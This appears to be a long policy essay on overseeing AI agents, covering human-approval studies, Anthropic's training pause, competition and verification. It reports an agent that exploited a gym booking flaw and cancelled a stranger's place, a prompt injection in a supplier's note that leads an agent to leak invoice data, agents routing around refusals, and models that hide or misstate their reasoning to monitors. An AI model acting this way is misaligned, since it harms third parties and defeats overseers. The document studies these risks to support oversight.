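The agencies rely heavily on human approval for high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions. The industry does too. Of the 21 systems that Wang and colleagues examined, 15 ask users to approve actions while the agent works. Three studies from 2026 measured how often people stop the actions they should stop.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers doing coding work. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying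 a lounge pass. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| Study | Who or what decided | Unwanted actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Testers, from ordinary prompts | 13.6% |
| Anthropic | An automated check | 89% |
| Yan | Participants, who approved each action | 59.6% |
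| Yan | A model, which sent doubtful actions to participants | 53.9% |
| Yan | Participants, who first set their own rules | 39.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Volunteers, from ordinary prompts | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Volunteers, who also saw the combined consequence | 75.8% |

The studies' tasks differed too much for a direct comparison. Anthropic's testers were busy with other work and had to recognise a dangerous computer command, whereas Yan's participants had no other work and read plain descriptions. Some of the unwanted actions in Yan's study were also fairly harmless. For example, most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which they may have found helpful.

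The most familiar reason people approve prompts carelessly is repetition. In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In normal use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably are safe, which is part of the problem, because users learn from each harmless prompt that approving is fine.

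Many users stop reading prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports in which agents damaged files, found that users had switched on automatic approval in 80 of them, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt contained too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. A sandbox is a better way to avoid constant prompts, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that sandboxes take work to maintain because someone has to configure each new capability.

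People don't necessarily become more careful when an assistant asks them fewer questions. In Yan's study, participants who set their own rules saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet they blocked the fewest unwanted actions. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions, compared with 40% among people who had to approve everything. Yan describes this as a gap between having a preference and committing to it. Setting the rules may have made people feel that the assistant was already under control, but Yan didn't test this. Some of this group were also recruited later, so people were not assigned to groups fully at random.

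Giving people better information seems to help more. In one of Hossain and colleagues' examples, which is similar to the procurement agent, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Hidden text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, and several steps later it asks for approval to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, and nothing in the approval prompt shows what the file contains. With ordinary prompts like this, volunteers approved 55% of the forbidden requests. The rate fell to 32.5% when they also saw the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps, and to 24.2% when the screen combined the relevant steps into one statement, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice data.

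Most of that improvement came from giving people more facts. The volunteers with the log and those with the combined statement had the same facts, and the difference between their results could be due to chance. The fuller screens also took longer to read, with a median of 33 seconds for the combined statement against 16 for an ordinary prompt. At that rate, reviewing all 500 invoices would take the company about four and a half hours a month, while reviewing only the 40 above $5,000 would take about 22 minutes, which makes careful attention more realistic. The screen should show the supplier's registered account, the matching order and delivery, and the total paid to that supplier this month.

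Even so, people with the best screen approved nearly a quarter of the forbidden requests, so a company shouldn't treat approval as its main protection. Anthropic draws a stronger conclusion and now lets an automated check handle most of Claude Code's actions by default. By its figures, the check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and the testers caught only 6 of those it missed, so asking a person as well would apparently have added very little.

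This result may not apply elsewhere. Anthropic makes the check, and its testers worked in a test environment where a mistake could not damage their own projects. The commands were also plainly dangerous, whereas spotting a bad payment may require knowing that the supplier went out of business last month. Someone in the accounts department may know this, but no classifier can infer it from the payment request. The check still missed 11% of the commands, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

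People also seem to take some decisions more seriously than others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. They probably reject many of those plans over quality rather than safety, but the rejections show that users read plans. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists reviewing plans and flagging irreversible actions among the alternatives to simple approve-or-reject prompts. It also cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt agents more often, so they may be shifting some of their attention from prompts to watching the agent work.

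*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, proposes that prompts also show whether the user can undo an action. It warns that an agent refused permission will usually look for another route to its goal. This is useful if the user objected only to one file, but not if they objected to the goal itself. A finance manager who rejects a payment should therefore be able to close the request, so the agent cannot resubmit it in smaller amounts.

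Attackers may also adapt to human reviewers. In work described in the Singapore document, Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. The approval screen should therefore take its facts from the company's own records and never from the agent's description.

### The agent that removed a stranger from a waiting list

In August 2026 an Australian case showed how a harmless-sounding task can go wrong. Andrew, who works at an AI company, had asked his AI assistant to book a fitness class. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the agent found a flaw in the gym's booking system and used it to book classes well beyond the normal time limit. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a class and asked the agent to move him up. It found that anyone could cancel anyone else's place, and it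 removed the person at the top of the list.

The agent told Andrew that it had "tested" the flaw and that he was now third, according to Cyber Daily. He asked it to undo the change, but it could not put the other customer back.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about the case on 11 August, the day after ABC News reported it. The notice calls the case an example of specification gaming, because the agent achieved what Andrew asked for in a way he had not explicitly approved. It also extends the guidance's restriction to individuals, advising them to approve their agents' actions, particularly when those actions might involve other people or outside services.

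Booking a fitness class is clearly a low-risk, non-sensitive task, so the guidance's main restriction would not have prevented the incident. The danger came from what the agent could reach while doing the task. Approval might have helped if the prompt had told Andrew that the agent was about to cancel another customer's place, but probably not if it had shown only a technical request to the booking system. Software outside the model could also have limited the agent to Andrew's own bookings, but few people could write such a rule themselves, so the assistant's maker would have to supply it.

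Andrew also could not control whether the agent's action could be undone. A company can arrange to cancel its own queued payments, but the user of a personal agent usually cannot restore a record that belongs to somebody else. The gym could have prevented the harm by checking that each cancellation came from the person who held the place. The notice tells organisations that run online services to expect agents to find and exploit such flaws quickly and at scale, and to check who is making each request.

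### Who is responsible for which safeguard

The maker of the agent's model, its user and the gym could each have done something to prevent the harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents leading AI developers, divides responsibility among five groups in its June 2026 brief, *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. The last column of the table applies this division to the procurement agent.

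| Group | Role in the brief | Duty in the procurement example |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Anticipate likely uses and defend against prompt injection | Make the Reader harder to fool |
| Deployers | Use sandboxes, least privilege, monitoring and, where appropriate, audit logs | Enforce the list of actions and the payment limits |
| Providers of tools and harnesses | Supply parts that others build into agents | Fix the compromised tool and warn customers |
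| Third parties | May be able to detect what an agent has authority to do | The bank refuses payments above the agent's limit |
| Users | Choose the agent's jobs, and grant or withdraw permissions | Finance staff decide on large payments |

A harness is the software around a model that runs its tools and keeps its memory. The brief describes what providers of tools and harnesses sell, but it gives them no specific duties in this division. This gap is important because the attack on the procurement agent began with a compromised tool. Elsewhere the brief mentions that some developers keep directories of tools they have vetted, which helps only if customers don't add others.

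The division fits the design-first position in one respect. The controls that limit damage most reliably belong to the deployer, who knows what a model developer cannot, such as which suppliers are genuine and how much the company can afford to lose. However, a small company that buys a finished product may have no way to change the product's sandbox or read its logs, and would then depend on the seller for safeguards that the brief assigns to deployers.

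The brief also points out that agents can do more damage when users grant them more permissions, but the studies of approval show that users judge individual requests poorly. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that prompts people click through may create an "illusion of oversight". Before blaming an accounts clerk for approving a fraudulent payment, a company should check how many prompts the clerk saw that day and what they showed.

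Neither document settles who pays when a safeguard fails. The agencies advise organisations to state in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns each risk. An internal policy can make a finance director responsible, but it cannot bind the company that made the faulty tool. The buyer needs a contract or a law that assigns liability to that company.

Some of the technical division is also unsettled. The Forum's open questions include how to grant permissions only when a task needs them and withdraw them immediately afterwards. Doing this is awkward for recurring work, which is much of what makes agents useful. A company could issue the invoice agent the same limited permissions for each daily run, but an agent whose tasks vary would need new ones every time.

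### A pause without a stated end

For sensitive tasks, the agencies' restriction amounts to a deployment pause. Under a strict reading, it would stop the invoice agent before the drafts stage, because live invoices contain confidential prices and the agent helps move money. Even the trial would need invoices with the confidential details removed.

On a looser reading, risk depends on the safeguards as well as the task, so an agent that can only prepare payments for staff to release might count as low-risk. Parts of the guidance support this reading. The agencies require human approval for high-impact actions and temporary credentials for privileged ones. An agent confined to trivial work would rarely need either. CISA's (2026) release notice also leaves the restriction out of its summary, which advises against broad or unrestricted access, "especially to sensitive data or critical systems".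 Two companies could therefore read the same advice and reach opposite decisions about the same agent.

The agencies do not state what evidence would end the restriction. They advise general caution until practices, evaluations and standards mature, but do not say how maturity would be tested or who would judge it. They also write that weaknesses in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agents "nearly impossible". Taken literally, this undermines graduated autonomy, because an organisation would have no reliable evidence for moving from one stage to the next.

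The difficulty is smaller if the organisation tests the controls rather than the model. For the invoice agent, a tester can check today whether the Actuator refuses a payment of $5,001 without approval, whether it ignores an account number from an invoice, and how long staff take to shut it down. With those controls in place, the company can also calculate the most it could lose before someone intervenes.

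The agencies had reasons not to set a single threshold, since they were writing for everyone from small businesses to power grid operators and the technology changes quickly. They could still have described the kind of evidence each class of task requires, such as a maximum loss for payments or a successful recovery exercise for systems that store records.

Organisations that already use agents for sensitive work have the least guidance. The agencies first note that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where few tasks are low-risk. Their restriction implies that operators should withdraw many of these agents, but the agencies don't say so or advise on which to withdraw first or how to avoid disrupting essential services.

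## Anthropic's delays in training and release

The six agencies wrote for organisations that use agents, but the companies that train the models can also delay training or release, before customers decide whether to deploy them. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several such delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which follows up his September call for the whole industry to slow down. The delays do not affect agents that customers already run.

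### What Anthropic is holding back

Anthropic has postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. Unlike the company's pause in training during the summer, this delay was not prompted by an incident.

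Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones) because the classifiers that block misuse, such as requests for help with hacking, were not good enough for them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the pause delayed some launches and that Anthropic limited its own use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research on making later models more capable.

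| Measure | What continues | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | Smaller-scale research and all existing products | January, or later if Anthropic is dissatisfied with its progress |
| Pause on general release | Sales of models already released | When the misuse classifiers are good enough |
| Limited internal use of one model | Testing of that model, and use of others | When testing and monitoring are good enough |
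| 14-day wait | Capabilities research with older models | Automatically, after 14 days |

The six-week delay applies to a model that Anthropic hasn't begun to pretrain, though some headlines described it as a delay in releasing a model. The pause on general release is a separate measure and has no set date.

A business whose agent runs on Claude would notice only that the next upgrade comes later. The delays don't affect Claude Haiku 4.5, the model behind the false murder tip. The limit on internal use is more relevant to unreleased models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face hacking.

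### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei gave two reasons in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors, which then help build the next generation. He wrote that this had sped up progress drastically since the summer and could exceed people's ability to understand and control the results. The other was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gave no calculation for this forecast.

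He also said that he had not supported a pause in 2023, when campaigners first called for one, because the models of that time could barely act as agents or deceive anyone. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models, however, misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. Amodei thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

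By that standard, six weeks is a small start. But in the November essay, Amodei calls a full pause in development infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

### What the extra weeks are for

The delay is meant to give Anthropic time to work on alignment and on the security of its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, before it trains a more capable model. Weight security matters for the design-first position because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the reference monitor, classifiers or logs that its maker put around it.

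Anthropic has also moved staff. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams that build and run its models, now work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others are moving from model-building teams. If 100 people spent all six weeks on this work, they would contribute about 11.5 person-years:

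100 × 6 ÷ 52 ≈ 11.5

Staff who stay after January will contribute much more than that, so the transfers may matter more than the date on which pretraining starts.

The delays give Anthropic time to design safeguards that work from outside the model (classifiers, monitoring and secure storage) and to do alignment training, which changes the model itself.

Outsiders can't easily tell a delay spent on safety from an ordinary gap in the schedule. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to the next stage of their training. Another replied that after such a public statement, someone inside the company would probably expose a sham. That offers some protection, but it relies on an employee taking a considerable personal risk.

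### A delay of two to three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026) reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and adds that it is probably slightly too low.

The group models how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. Here it assumed that pretraining would start six weeks late while other research and development continued. On the median estimate, the developer makes up 39 or 40 of the 42 days. This is plausibly because researchers keep improving their methods during the wait, so the delayed training run produces a better model.

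The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the model because it recurs with every new generation. If the developer kept to it throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, the median delay would be about two weeks for the full automation of AI research and about four weeks for the automation of nearly all white-collar work. Amodei's essay proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. The group estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months, on the generous assumption that the requirement began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. All of these estimates are highly uncertain.

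Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared AI development to driving in thick fog near a cliff, where the sensible response is to stop the car, and he now likens Amodei's offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres per hour. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that self-improvement will take six more generations of Claude to reach the level he fears. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and the effective delay would be shorter if older models can do useful research in the meantime.

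The forecast of 2 to 3 days covers only when capabilities arrive. It doesn't count what Anthropic's staff achieve in six weeks, such as making the weights harder to steal, or any influence on other companies. If a thief would otherwise have stolen the next model, the security work could be worth far more than a few days.

However, the forecast makes it harder to accept Amodei's claim that six weeks is "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the forecast is right, Anthropic gives up very little of its position, at least in research. The delay could still be expensive commercially, because customers would wait longer for a better product. But a company's willingness to lose a few days of progress is weak evidence that it would accept a much longer delay.

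### Competition as an objection to both responses

A company that designs its agents carefully has to test them for longer, limit their tools and pay for monitoring. A rival that skips this work can sell a more capable agent sooner, and customers may not notice the difference until something goes wrong. This is a serious objection to relying on the design-first position, because its techniques don't help if companies have strong reasons not to use them.

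Competition also makes it hard for one company to pause. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. If Anthropic stopped for a year, competitors that carried on would probably overtake it and build the most advanced models. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so even if every American company paused, they could safely do so only for a limited time unless China joined in.

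The two objections are not quite equally strong. A bank that buys a well-designed agent is safer even if every other bank buys a bad one. A developer that delays a dangerous model also prevents the harm the model would have done during the delay. But if the danger is that someone builds a system nobody can control, neither careful design nor a delay at one company is enough.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, draws on more than two dozen sources. According to them, many employees at the two companies no longer believe that their employers can safely release their most powerful models, which have been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. In debates within the companies, some want to keep future models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones. Employees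 who know what release would involve fear that executives will put profits first.

OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if that hurt the company. Its point about internal models is hard to dispute after the Hugging Face break-in, but it also means that Anthropic's pause on general release can't fully address its employees' concerns.

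The sources also describe models that hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for human monitors. This strengthens the case for checking a model's actions with external software, but makes it harder to tell whether the model would try to evade those checks.

Amodei responds to competition with what he calls the "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. A leading company has more of this kind of influence, but he admits that staying ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, which is a bad bargain if even the best safety practices are inadequate.

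Some signs suggest that competitors would accept limits. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, notes that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's September proposal within a day, although Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had dissented two days earlier. Investors also do not seem to have punished Anthropic for the delay. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the November announcement. This was less than two weeks after its initial public offering, which Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, describes as the largest on record. The rise may only mean that investors expected the delay to cost little, which would fit the forecast.

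Amodei wants legislation because public agreement does not bind anyone. His proposals include mandatory risk assessments and testing, and government authority to block the training or release of models that present an unacceptable risk. He also opposes weakening existing liability for harm. A rule that applied to every company would help with both objections because no company could gain by skipping the required safeguards or by continuing while others waited. Parekh recalls that the US government has already restrained AI companies, taking Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026 and then restricting access to OpenAI's.

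A national law would not bind China. Lifland and his colleagues think making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international agreement. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race. Amodei also wants coordination with China, but he puts more emphasis on what companies and democratic governments can do first.

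### A common limit that companies could measure

If several companies agreed to slow down, each would need to know that the others were keeping to the same limit. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested basing limits partly on pretraining loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss measures how well a model compresses text after pretraining. Under Pachocki's proposal, each company would commit not to train past a certain loss until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December by publishing the company's figures.

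For a text of N tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to each correct token before seeing it, the loss is

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) ÷ N

Researchers often convert a model's loss to perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model that gives each one a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. An inspector could measure perplexity directly if all the companies used the same text and the same way of counting tokens.

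Kaplan likes loss as a research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. A company could stop pretraining at the agreed loss and keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning, which Mills names as one of the main drivers of recent progress. A useful limit would therefore have to cover later training as well.

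### The White House deadlines

On 29 September, six of the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI) also made voluntary safety commitments to the government by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an invitation for the companies to press ahead and police themselves.

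The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company is to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, both to monitor the safety of its models. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set a January date for board reviews. Faisal notes that missing a deadline carries no penalty.

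The auditors are due in January, a month before the minimum standards, so they may at first have no common standard to audit against. Each company also hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to upset its client.

### What outsiders would need to check

Anyone can verify the pause on general release by checking whether a model is on sale. Verifying most of Anthropic's other claims, and most claims about well-designed agents, requires access to the company's systems.

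| Claim | What an outsider could examine | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining has not started | Records of what the company's computers are running | The company might relabel the work as an experiment |
| Security is good enough to resume | Attempts by hired testers to steal the weights | The company needs to set the passing standard in advance |
| Nobody used a new model in capabilities research for 14 days | Logs of who used the model and for what | The same coding work can serve safety and capabilities |
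| Misuse classifiers are ready | Repeated attacks by people who adapt to failures | Publishing details could help attackers |
| An agent's system limits the harm it can do | Attacks on the whole system, including indirect routes | Each new tool or permission requires another test |

Johnson reports that outside evaluators from METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture already work inside Anthropic with "employee-like access". Amodei compares such evaluators to supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff, and regards them as the key to verifying any commitment to slow down.

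Besides access, evaluators need to be able to publish what they find. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate reason, particularly for a company trying to slow the race, but the redactions leave readers unable to judge whether the conclusions follow from the evidence.

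A government agency could reduce this problem by reading the full evidence in confidence, as bank regulators do, and publishing whether the company had met its stated conditions. The agency would need technical staff, a right to inspect without an invitation and the power to act on its findings. Lifland favours a cap on the computing power used for AI research, while Amodei prefers deciding whether a model is safe enough to train or release. Checking the cap would be easier for the agency than making that decision. Lifland argues that disputed judgements about risk are unavoidable with today's methods, though he would rather the government made them than the companies.

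None of this will exist by January. Anthropic could resume pretraining before the minimum standards are due, based on its own judgement that security and alignment have improved enough. To make that decision credible, it could publish its conditions for resuming and let its embedded evaluators state, without redactions, whether it had met each one.
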